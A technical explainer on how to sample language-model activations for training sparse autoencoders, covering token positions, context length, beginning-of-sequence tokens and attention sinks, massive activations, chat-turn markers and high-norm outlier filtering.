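# Choosing token positions, context length and outlier handling when sampling activations to train sparse dictionaries

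## How a dictionary gets its training examples

A sparse dictionary describes the internal state of a language model. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. The dictionary rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable thing, such as a city or an error in a piece of code. Researchers find these directions by training a small neural network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on millions or billions of examples from the language model, so the directions depend on which examples they choose.

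### Tokens, activations and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. A few tokens mark structure instead. A beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) opens an input, an end-of-sequence token closes it, and padding tokens bring short inputs up to a common length. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has one vector, called an activation, for each token position. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, and each of these vectors has 2,304 coordinates.

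Researchers usually collect activations from the residual stream, a concept that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream is a running vector at each token position, and every layer adds its output to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, calls the stream the bottleneck between earlier and later layers. A small error there can therefore noticeably worsen the model's predictions.

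Information in these models flows only forward, so the activation at position 500 depends only on tokens 1 to 500 of that input. The same word therefore gives different activations in different places, and each training example reflects the text before the word as well as the word itself.

### The autoencoder and its scores

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation x into M non-negative numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into an approximation of x:

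f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = D f(x) + c

Here W and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all learned during training. M is much larger than the number of coordinates in x; in Gemma Scope it ranges from about 16,000 to about a million. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero, so most of the M numbers are zero for each token. Each column of D is one direction of the dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call the M learned units latents and reserve "feature" for properties that the language model itself represents. A latent fires on a token when its value for that token is above zero.

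For one activation, the Gemma Scope loss is

ℓ(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty of λ for each latent that fires. Older SAEs instead penalize the sum of the latent values (an L1 penalty). *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without a penalty, the network could reproduce its inputs without separating anything in them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents on each token. BatchTopK applies the same idea to a whole batch of tokens at once, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

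Practitioners judge the result mainly by these quantities:

- L0 is the average number of latents that fire per token.
- The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − mean‖x − x̂‖² / mean‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation. The ratio on its own is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).
- Delta loss is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations.

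Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and reported an L0 below 300 and an FVE of at least 65%. Such scores are hard to interpret on their own. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B that reached an FVE of 99.96% but missed a third of the variance outside one dominant direction. Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss difference between the intact model and one with its activations zeroed out, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted was no better at prediction than a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

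These scores are also averages over some set of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues computed theirs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, with special tokens masked out, so their scores don't cover later positions such as 5,000.

### From documents to training batches

Collection begins with documents, often from a corpus similar to the language model's training data. Gemma Scope, for example, uses text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. The pipeline then cuts the documents to a training context length, the maximum number of tokens the model receives at once. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens throughout, while *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,024 for two of its models and 2,048 for a third.

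Next, the language model processes each piece of text with its weights frozen, and the pipeline records the vector at every position of the chosen layer, then drops some positions. Gemma Scope leaves out BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. Ghosh and colleagues also remove BOS (the first token often acts as an attention sink, which draws attention from later tokens whatever its meaning). They also discard any activation whose norm, or length, exceeds ten times a reference value.

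The next step is to rescale the activations. Their raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations from each site by a fixed number for that site, which lets them reuse the same sparsity coefficient λ across the model. Gao and colleagues scale each activation separately to unit length.

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a batch from one document would contain many near-duplicate activations. To avoid this, the pipeline collects activations from many texts in a buffer and shuffles them before drawing batches. Gemma Scope shuffles in buckets of about a million activations. Lieberum and colleagues guess that a perfect shuffle would help little, but they did not check this systematically. Gemma Scope trains each SAE on between 4 and 16 billion activations, in batches of 4,096.

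Some groups store the activations on disk before training. For Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations from a single site take about 100 tebibytes. Others, like Ghosh and colleagues, generate activations during training and use each one once. Storing them lets a group try a different λ or number of latents without rerunning the language model, though changing the context length still requires rerunning it.

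### The loss as an average over positions

Each training example comes from a pair: a document d and a position t in it. Write q(d, t) for the share of training examples that come from that pair, and x(d, t) for the activation there. Training then minimises

L = Σ q(d, t) · ℓ(x(d, t))

with the sum over all documents and positions. Templeton and colleagues write the same thing more briefly, as an expectation over x. The longer form is useful because it shows where each step of the pipeline acts.

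The choice of corpus sets the weight of each document. Context length affects both q and x(d, t). If the pipeline keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, q is zero for the 5,000th token of a long document. If it cuts the document into consecutive windows of 1,024 tokens, that token stays in the sample, at position 904 of the fifth window. The model then processes it with 903 preceding tokens instead of 4,999, which changes the vector x(d, t).

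Dropping a position sets its q to zero and raises q a little for all the others. The size of the effect depends on the context length, since the first token is one of 64 positions in one recipe and one of 1,024 in another. A norm filter is less neutral than a position rule because it selects on the activation's value and may remove almost every token of one kind.

Rescaling changes the vectors but not q. Multiplying every activation by the same factor is equivalent to changing λ, because halving the activations, for example, cuts the squared errors to a quarter but leaves the penalty per active latent unchanged. Scaling each activation to length one also reduces the influence of long vectors relative to short ones.

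Unlike the other steps, shuffling changes only the mix of tokens within each batch, not q over the whole run. Under BatchTopK, the tokens in a batch share a limit on the number of active latents, so the mix also affects which latents fire.

Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling for selecting a small part of the same activation stream. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already selected. On Gemma-2-2B, random sampling left the mean activation norm unchanged, while farthest-point sampling raised it by 19% when selecting 50 million tokens and by 29% when selecting 5 million. Dictionaries trained on random samples generally had better reconstruction, but in 79% of matched comparisons the latents from farthest-point sampling scored higher on automated interpretability, a test of how well a language model can describe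 what makes a latent fire.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the same features as one trained on all of it, if training succeeds and the data determine the features uniquely. The theorem also requires both runs to weight the population in the same way. Changing the context length or the rule for dropping tokens breaks that assumption, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect the same dictionary. Convergence is slow even when the theorem applies. With BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 29% of latents at 50 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token reference.

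### When a latent forms

Suppose a feature has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and appears with strength a on a fraction p of the sampled tokens. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction misses a vector of length a on each of those tokens. The squared error is a² there, or pa² averaged over all tokens. Now add a latent with exactly that direction, which fires at value a whenever the feature is present and never otherwise. The error disappears and the charge λ takes its place on the same tokens, so the average cost is pλ. The saving per token is

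pa² − pλ = p(a² − λ)

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) derives this reduction in loss, p(a² − λ), for features of strength a = 1, where it becomes p(1 − λ). If a² is below λ, giving the feature a latent increases the loss, however common the feature is. Above that threshold, frequency matters because the number of latents is limited. With N latents, the loss is lowest when they go to the N features with the largest values of p(a² − λ). If all features are equally strong, these are the N most frequent.

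A rare feature can save nearly as much as a more common one if it is stronger. With λ = 0.1, a feature of strength 1 on one token in 1,000 saves 0.00090 per token, and a feature of strength 3 on one token in 10,000 saves 0.00089. Halving the second feature's share of the sample, for instance by cutting texts shorter, halves its saving, even though the language model hasn't changed. This is because p in the formula is the sum of q(d, t) over the pairs where the feature is present, so it depends on the sample.

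The saving differs for other types of SAE. With an L1 penalty, it is p(a − λ/2)² once a exceeds λ/2. TopK has no λ, but only k latents can be active on each token, so a new latent has to reduce the error by more than the one it displaces. The formula also ignores the constant vector c, which can absorb part of a very common feature, but the correction is negligible for rare features.

Decent evidence suggests that frequency works roughly like this in practice. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and checked which had their own latent. Names that are frequent in text nearly always did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which for their largest SAE means somewhat rarer than one token in 12 million. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a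 billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live latents. But the SAEs and Claude 3 Sonnet trained on very similar mixtures of text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in the model's was responsible. A rare element may lack a latent because the SAE had few examples of it (a small p in the formula) or because the language model itself represents it weakly (a small a). Better sampling can fix only a small p.

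### Where the idealisation breaks down

Real features overlap and occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, it merges parts of correlated features into one latent. They think both conditions almost certainly hold for language models. In the extreme case, where two features always appear together at fixed strengths, a single latent for their sum removes the same error as two separate latents but incurs a sparsity penalty of λ instead of 2λ. Separating them requires data in which one occurs without the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states more generally that sparsity singles out a set of directions when examples tend to activate one coordinate at a time. A narrow sample can therefore leave out some features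 and cause the SAE to merge others that a broader sample would have kept separate.

A feature that varies along a curve or surface can also take up many latents, each covering a small piece of it. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features for this reason. It is not yet known whether this happens in real models.

Even if a latent would lower the loss, the SAE still has to learn it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that, for an isolated feature, the average size of the decoder's updates is proportional to the feature's frequency. Under plain gradient descent, a feature a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to learn. Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, reduces this difference but doesn't eliminate it. A run over 4 billion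 tokens contains about 4,000 examples of a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, and whether that is enough depends on the optimiser as well as on p(a² − λ).

Dead latents shrink the budget further. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Up to 90% of their latents died without countermeasures, while 7% died in their largest SAE with countermeasures. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, so the effective N was about 12 million rather than the nominal 34 million. Under the 10-million-token definition, a latent that correctly responds to something occurring once in 20 million tokens will often count as dead.

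None of these complications helps the dictionary learn a feature that is absent from the sample. If p is zero, the saving is zero however strong the feature is, and no update pushes a latent towards it. A feature can be absent even when the corpus contains many suitable documents, for example if it arises only after several thousand tokens of one input and the pipeline cuts every input at 1,024.

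The finished dictionary may still partly represent the feature, though. When someone applies the SAE to a long text, the encoder still multiplies the new activation by W, and latents with overlapping directions may fire. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, even if the city had no latent of its own. Any part of the feature that the directions of the firing latents don't cover becomes part of the reconstruction error.

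## Leaving out beginning-of-sequence tokens and attention sinks

In many language models, the first token of an input has an activation vector at least ten times as long as an ordinary token's, and the vector is almost the same whatever the text. Many pipelines therefore drop the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). However, masking only BOS can miss other tokens with similar activations, while dropping every special token removes too much.

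### How the first token becomes an outlier

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description. It uses "activation" for the value of a single coordinate of the vector, and calls a value massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces around 40,000 values at that layer, and at most four are massive. These always occur in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline.

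Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the origin of these values. Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. For every token, each of the attention block's several heads spreads a total weight of one over that token and the ones before it. The first token has nothing before it, so all its weight falls on itself, and the attention block amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix that is the same for every text. In the early layers, these matrices steer the first token's vector towards one direction, s.

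An early feed-forward block then amplifies whatever lies along s. For such a token, coordinate k of the block's output is roughly

output_k ≈ g_k (s · h)²

where h is the token's vector after normalisation and g_k is a gain fixed by the block's weights. The gain is enormous for a few coordinates and small for the rest. Because of the square, a token at a wide angle to s gets almost nothing, while one close to s gets thousands. The few high-gain coordinates share nearly the same s, so they jump together and in almost fixed proportions.

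These values persist because each block only adds to the residual stream. Later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the same coordinates, until one or more blocks near the end add roughly the opposite values and cancel them. In LLaMA2-7B, the second of 32 layers adds the large values and the 31st cancels them, so these vectors are present at almost any layer where a dictionary might be trained.

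At least in the Llama and Qwen families, whether a token produces massive activations depends far more on its position than on which token it is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item of seven such models in first position, and over 98% of them produced massive activations. The same items rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines can also produce massive activations in a similar way, because several attention heads in the early layers make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, almost as if nothing came before them.

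The values also vary little between texts. Over 100 sequences, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest coordinate in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B the standard deviation was only about 1% of the mean. However, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that the values keep growing from layer to layer in Gemma-2-2B and some Gemma 3 models, rather than staying constant, perhaps because these models also normalise the output of each block.

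### Why attention rests there

Before each block, the model divides a token's vector by its length, up to a constant factor. For a first token, two or three coordinates make up nearly all of that length, so the division shrinks the other coordinates almost to zero. The result is a sparse vector that hardly depends on the word. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations have cosine similarities close to 1 once those activations appear, though the vectors differed before.

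An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each available token, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys have a larger dot product with the query. The first token's vector is constant, so its key is too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens have a larger dot product with this key than with the keys of other tokens, so most of the weight goes to the first token by default, making it an attention sink.

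The head then copies a "value" vector from each token in proportion to its weight. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's value vectors in LLaMA3-8B are much shorter than those of other tokens. The weights have to sum to one, but a head can still add little to the residual stream by putting, say, 90% of its weight on the first token, which acts as the sink.

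Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much the model depends on the massive coordinates by changing them once, at the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to infinity, and cut average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing, which shows that the model needs these values even though they carry almost no information about the text.

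Models vary in how much they depend on these values. When Owen and colleagues repeated the test on more models, zeroing the values raised Gemma-2-2B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.05 to 101.73, but Gemma-2-9B's only from 6.38 to 7.09. They found no reliable way to predict which models would be badly affected.

### Large values without sinks, and sinks without large values

Sun, Chen and colleagues presented massive activations as the cause of the concentrated attention. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can have either without much of the other. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time, and recorded the largest activation coordinate and the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads concentrate their attention on a sink.

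| Change to the model or its training | Largest coordinate | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Element-wise function in place of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the current token | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |

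Extra normalisation made massive activations much smaller but left the attention sinks in place. Leaving early positions out of the training loss removed most of the sinks but made the largest activation coordinate ten times larger. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help attention heads concentrate on nearby text, and that massive activations are one convenient way to build them. Adding the gate gives heads another way to switch themselves off, and nearly eliminates both sinks and massive activations.

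Large activation norms and heavy attention cause different problems for sparse dictionaries. A vector with a very large norm distorts the squared error, while changing the activation at a heavily attended position can disrupt a running model.

### How much of the squared error is at stake

Suppose the first token's norm is r times that of the other tokens, and the context has T tokens. Its share of the total squared norm is

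r² / (r² + T − 1)

With r = 10, the first token holds 100/163, or 61%, of the squared norm in a 64-token context and 100/1,123, or 9%, in a 1,024-token context. Ten is a low estimate of r for some models. For LLaMA2-7B, a rough calculation from the published coordinate sizes gives a ratio above 100. At r = 100, the first token would hold 91% of the squared norm even in a 1,024-token context.

The share matters because an SAE that reconstructs nothing has a squared error equal to the squared norm. If a dictionary reconstructs the first token perfectly and accounts for 70% of the squared norm everywhere else, its overall score at r = 10 is 88% on 64-token contexts and 73% on 1,024-token ones. Two groups using these context lengths could therefore publish different scores for the same dictionary, even though it does equally well on ordinary text in both cases. The high FVE that Delisle and Tan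 found for a poor dictionary, described above, is an extreme case of the same problem.

The effect on what the dictionary learns is much smaller than these shares suggest. A BOS token at the start of the input attends only to itself, so its activation at a given layer is the same vector in every text, and one latent with that direction removes all of its error. In the formula from the previous section, p is 1/64 and a² is 100, so the latent reduces the error by about 1.6 per token before the penalty, which is more than the squared norm of an ordinary token. The SAE should learn this latent very early, and from then on BOS contributes almost no error. The activations of other first tokens aren't exactly constant, but a latent can vary its value to match small changes in their norm, and the remaining error is no larger than an ordinary activation.

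A separate bias used only at the first position could replace even that one latent by storing the average first-token vector. The decoder's constant vector c can't do this because the SAE adds it at every position. For a BOS token, the bias would reproduce the activation exactly. For other first tokens, the experiment in which average values left LLaMA2-7B's predictions intact suggests that a constant would preserve the part that later tokens rely on.

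Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently firing latents in several dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all with 64-token contexts. The third most frequent was always a first-position latent. Its large values occurred only at the first token and were nearly identical, but it also fired weakly on many later tokens, so it was active on about 30% of all tokens. Gao and colleagues could not interpret the weak values and suspect interference from other directions. Some dictionaries had two such latents, and there always seemed to be another latent pointing in almost the opposite direction, apparently to cancel the spurious firing. With 32 latents allowed per token, a latent that fires on 30% of tokens uses about 1% of the allowed activations.

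These dictionaries learned a first-position latent even though Gao and colleagues had scaled every activation to unit length, which reduces the first token's share from 61% to 1/64. Without such scaling, keeping the first token can also disturb training indirectly, because a single scale factor computed over 64-token contexts at r = 10 would be 1.6 times too large for ordinary tokens. Dropping the token avoids this. If the token is BOS, dropping it loses nothing, since its activation is always the same and the dictionary can't learn about anything that varies from it.

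### Putting a dictionary into a running model

In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that first positions are far easier to reconstruct than others, relative to their size. Yet at the layers where the first token has a large norm, first positions also had significantly worse delta loss, the change in downstream loss when reconstructions replace the original activations. At the earliest layers and the final one, where the norm is closer to normal, error and loss had their usual relationship. They consider this consistent with the large-norm component being important for attention at later tokens, not for the first token's own prediction.

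An error that is small relative to the activation can still be large in absolute terms. At r = 10, a squared error of 1% leaves an error vector as long as an ordinary activation. Normalisation shrinks the error along with the rest of the activation, but the altered key enters the attention scores of every later token in each later layer.

Suppose a head places 80% of its attention weight on the sink, and an imperfect reconstruction lowers the sink's attention score by one unit. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of these scores, so the ratio of the sink's weight to the weight on all other tokens falls from 4 to about 1.5. The other tokens' share doubles, from 20% to 40%. Their value vectors have normal length, so the head now writes twice as much into the residual stream as it should.

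Delta loss is best measured by replacing activations only at the kinds of positions included in the dictionary's training data, and keeping the original vectors at the first token and any other sink. The result shows how well the dictionary works on ordinary tokens. Including the sinks measures something different, and a dictionary trained without them will probably do badly.

The same caution applies when interpreting latents. An encoder that multiplies activations by a matrix produces ten times the response to a vector that is ten times as long and at the same angle. Even if a dictionary was trained without first tokens, they can still make up many of a latent's strongest examples, and those activations have no reliable meaning.

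### Sinks that a BOS mask misses

The simplest filter drops every token whose identifier matches BOS. It removes nothing if the model runs without BOS, as Sun, Chen and colleagues ran theirs by default. In Llama and Qwen models, almost any word at the start then becomes the outlier, so the filter should drop position 1 whatever token is there.

Gemma behaves differently. On a short test sentence, Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when BOS was included. In the Gemma 3 models, they persisted without BOS but were much smaller. Omitting BOS therefore removes or shrinks the outlier, but it also made every Gemma model in the comparison worse at predicting text. A dictionary trained on activations collected without BOS would describe the model in a state that its users normally avoid. It is better to include BOS when running the model and drop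 its activation afterwards.

Sinks can also appear later in the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues sort models into three groups:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the starting token has massive activations.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first full stop or newline has them too.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

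Owen and colleagues found massive activations at words such as "polished" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, so a fixed list of tokens to drop won't carry over from one model to another. Removing BOS can also move the attention sink. In a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, attention rested on BOS when it was present, but was otherwise split between the first word and the full stop.

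To fill every window, pipelines often pack documents by joining them end to end and cutting the result into equal pieces. As Gu and colleagues point out, a piece can then begin with any token from the middle of a document. That token is likely to be a sink because it comes first, but a filter that removes BOS tokens by identifier will keep it. The same filter may drop a BOS token from the middle of the window, where it can attend to the previous document and may not be an outlier.

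The first tokens' share of the squared norm depends on the attention mask. Some pipelines block attention between documents, so the first token of each document attends only to itself. If a 1,024-token window holds ten documents and each first token has ten times the usual norm, those ten tokens account for 1,000/2,014, or about 50%, of the squared norm. A filter that drops only the first position of the window would leave nine of them in the data.

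### Finding sinks by norm and attention

Since sinks vary so much between models, it is safer to look for them before collecting billions of activations. The large-norm kind are easy to spot, but the 2026 experiments show that norm alone could miss a sink or flag a token that few heads attend to. A check can combine both measurements:

1. Run about 100 long texts through the model with the same BOS setting, packing and attention mask that the full collection will use. Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens.
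2. At the layer the dictionary will describe, divide each token's norm by the median norm. Flag ratios above a chosen limit, such as 5 or 10, and note which coordinates are responsible. Massive activations recur in the same few.
3. In the layers that follow, measure how much attention each token receives from later ones. Perfectly even attention would give each token a weight of 1/i from the token at position i, so multiply each weight by i before averaging. A score of 1 then means an even share, and a sink scores far above it. If the mask separates documents, count i from the start of the document.
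4. Do this for each head as well as for the average over heads, since only some heads have sinks.
5. Sort the flagged tokens by identity and by position, both in the window and in their own document. This shows whether a simple position rule would catch them all.
6. Compare the flagged vectors with one another. Cosine similarities near 1 mean that they carry little information about the text.

Averaging only over later tokens matters in the third step because a plain total would favour early positions, which more tokens can attend to.

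A token with a high norm, heavy attention and a nearly constant vector can be left out of training, because the dictionary would learn nothing of interest from it. When the dictionary runs inside the model, the activation at that position should be left unchanged. A token that receives heavy attention but has an ordinary norm and a variable vector is better kept for training, since it doesn't distort the squared error and may carry content. Its reconstruction still needs testing in the running model. Whether to exclude a token with a high norm that few heads attend to is a separate decision about norm filters. The thresholds in this procedure are matters of judgement, and those used in studies of massive activations were not chosen for dictionary training.

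Attention weights for long texts take up a lot of space, but a small sample is enough to choose a rule for the full run. The check needs to be repeated for each layer that gets a dictionary. At a layer before the jump in norm, the first token has an ordinary norm, though later layers will still turn it into a sink.

### What is lost with chat-turn markers

Chat models also use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking. A pipeline that drops all special tokens removes these along with BOS. In some chat formats, the token that ends a turn is also the end-of-sequence token, so a pipeline that filters out end-of-sequence tokens can remove end-of-turn tokens by accident.

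*Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against such a broad exclusion. Its method, FAST, trains SAEs on dialogues in the model's own chat format, with all markers in place, and runs each dialogue separately instead of packing several into a window. The paper compares FAST with two baselines that use packed windows of 2,048 tokens, one with ordinary pretraining text and the other with the same dialogues as FAST. The comparison covers seven Llama and Qwen models, with each SAE trained on about 41 million tokens.

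For one SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the error on special tokens was about 23 times lower with FAST than with packed pretraining text. Most of that gain came from the choice of data, since switching to packed dialogues cut the error by a factor of 13. Running the dialogues separately, as FAST does, cut it by a further factor of 1.8. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same 2,048-token limit for both methods, the error on special tokens was about six times lower with separate dialogues than with packed ones. FAST's latents also seemed clearer on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where an automated grader gave 21.1% of them one of the top two interpretability scores, compared with 10.2% for packed dialogues and 7.0% for pretraining text.

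Li and colleagues then used the dictionaries to steer the models. They chose latents that fire strongly on special tokens, such as the markers that open a turn or introduce the speaker's role. They added these latents' directions to the residual stream at various strengths while the models answered 1,010 instructions. Moderate strengths, from 15 to 50, made the answers more relevant and engaging, but strengths above 100 made them repetitive.

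This shows that directions linked to these tokens can improve or worsen the output. It is weaker evidence that each latent represents something specific, because the structure of a conversation depends on these markers and almost any strong change to them might alter the answer. This result also gives no reason to keep BOS, whose activation is the same in every dialogue. The reconstruction results are a stronger reason to keep turn markers, since a dictionary trained on few examples of them reconstructs them badly.

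Turn markers are also worth keeping because, in the middle of a conversation, their activations can reflect everything before them, including what the user has asked. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the last token before the reply, which in most chat formats belongs to the turn's opening marker. If the model already represents a refusal or the language of its answer by then, that activation is a natural place to look for it. With one such position in every 500 tokens, excluding them reduces the data by 0.2% but removes every example of the activation that produces the first word of a reply.

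For a chat model, the exclusion list should start with padding and the first position, and include a turn marker only if the check shows that it is a nearly constant outlier. Some markers may be, particularly the opening ones, because they follow the same few tokens in every conversation. If a system prompt is identical throughout the data, all its tokens, including its markers, have exactly the same activations every time, so copies after the first add no information.

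## High-norm outliers: filter, rescale or change the encoder

A token with an unusually long activation vector carries extra weight in the loss and can take latents away from other tokens. Rescaling, filtering and changing the encoder each fix different parts of this problem, and some of them discard information that a dictionary might need.

### What a large norm does to training

Any high-norm vector contributes disproportionately to the squared error, just as a first token does. If 99 tokens have norm 1, one has norm 10, and the SAE's error is the same proportion of each vector's norm, the token with norm 10 accounts for about half of the loss.

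The encoder adds a separate problem. Before any bias, the score of latent i on activation x is an inner product,

w_i · x = ‖w_i‖ ‖x‖ cos(w_i, x)

where w_i is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. Suppose all rows have length one. On an ordinary token of norm 1, a relevant latent with a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5. On the token of norm 10, a latent with a cosine of only 0.06 scores 0.6. If both compete for the last place under BatchTopK, the nearly irrelevant one wins. Under ordinary TopK this can't happen, because every token has its own k places and the norm multiplies all the scores on a token equally.

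The number of latents that a token activates by chance rises steeply with its norm. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64. With 65,536 random latents and a firing threshold of 0.5, a token of norm 1 would activate essentially none by chance, a token of norm 10 about 45, and a token of norm 100 about 24,500. Real latents are not random and have biases, so these numbers only show how steep the effect is.

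If the sample includes high-norm tokens, training discourages the SAE from activating thousands of irrelevant latents on them, because doing so would produce an enormous reconstruction error. When the activations at these tokens are nearly constant, a few latents are enough to reconstruct them. *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* reports a separate peak at the low end of the distribution of active latents per token, which it tentatively attributes to BOS tokens. If that is right, high-norm tokens don't always activate many latents. But an SAE that has never trained on such tokens gets no training signal to keep its latents inactive on them.

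### Four remedies on one example

The simplest treatment, which Lieberum and colleagues use for Gemma Scope, divides every activation from a site by the same number s:

x′ = x / s

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* multiplies activations by √d divided by their mean norm, where d is the number of coordinates, and stores the factor in each checkpoint so that users can apply it too. Scaling by a fixed factor doesn't change the norm of one token's activation relative to another's.

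Gao and colleagues give each token its own factor, so that every vector has length one:

u = x / ‖x‖

To return to the original scale, a user has to keep ‖x‖ and multiply the reconstruction by it. A norm filter instead keeps x only if

‖x‖ ≤ c · median norm

for some chosen c. Finally, one can leave the activations alone and change the encoder's score to

e^b ‖x‖^a cos(w_i, x) + b_i

where a and b are learned and b_i is the latent's bias. With a = 1 this is the usual inner product, up to a constant factor. With a = 0 the norm has no influence on the score.

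The table shows these applied to the 100 tokens above, with b and the biases set to zero. The fixed factor is the root-mean-square norm, 1.41.

| Treatment | Long token's share of the loss | Irrelevant latent, long token | Relevant latent, ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| One fixed factor | 50% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Unit norm for each token | 1% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Filter at 5 times the median | 0% | absent | 0.50 |
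| New score with a = 0.26 | 50% | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Rescaling every activation to unit norm corrects both effects and keeps every token, but it discards the absolute strength of features. If a feature adds a vector of length 2 to two tokens with norms 4 and 10, its strength after rescaling is 0.5 on one and 0.2 on the other. This is arguably reasonable, because each block of the language model also divides the activation by its norm before using it. But the norm still matters to the model, because it affects how much an addition changes the activation's direction. A perpendicular addition of length 10 turns a vector of length 100 by about 6 degrees, but turns one of length 10,000 by less than a tenth of a degree.

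The new score changes which latents fire but not the loss, so the high-norm token still has half the weight in the loss. Filtering out the token fixes both problems, but the dictionary is then unreliable wherever such a token occurs.

### Where to put the cutoff

Few papers report a norm cutoff. Ghosh and colleagues set theirs at ten times a reference norm. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), an open collection of dictionaries for seven Qwen models, drops activations with extremely large norms but does not state its cutoff. The team found these outliers mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of each input.

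Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B. The choice made no difference at layers 7 and 18, where all three removed the same 0.8% of tokens, so no token had a norm between 5 and 20 times the median. At layer 30, cutoffs of 5 and 10 removed 0.82% of tokens, but a cutoff of 20 removed none.

At layer 18, the excluded tokens accounted for nearly all the variance along the first principal component (PC1), whose share of the total variance fell from 99.1% to 2.5% without them.

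Dropping tokens by position sometimes works as well as filtering by norm. In Llama-3.1-8B with BOS, dropping only the first position reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3%. But the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and fell only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, because large outliers also occur later in the text. A norm filter can remove these later outliers without a list of positions or words.

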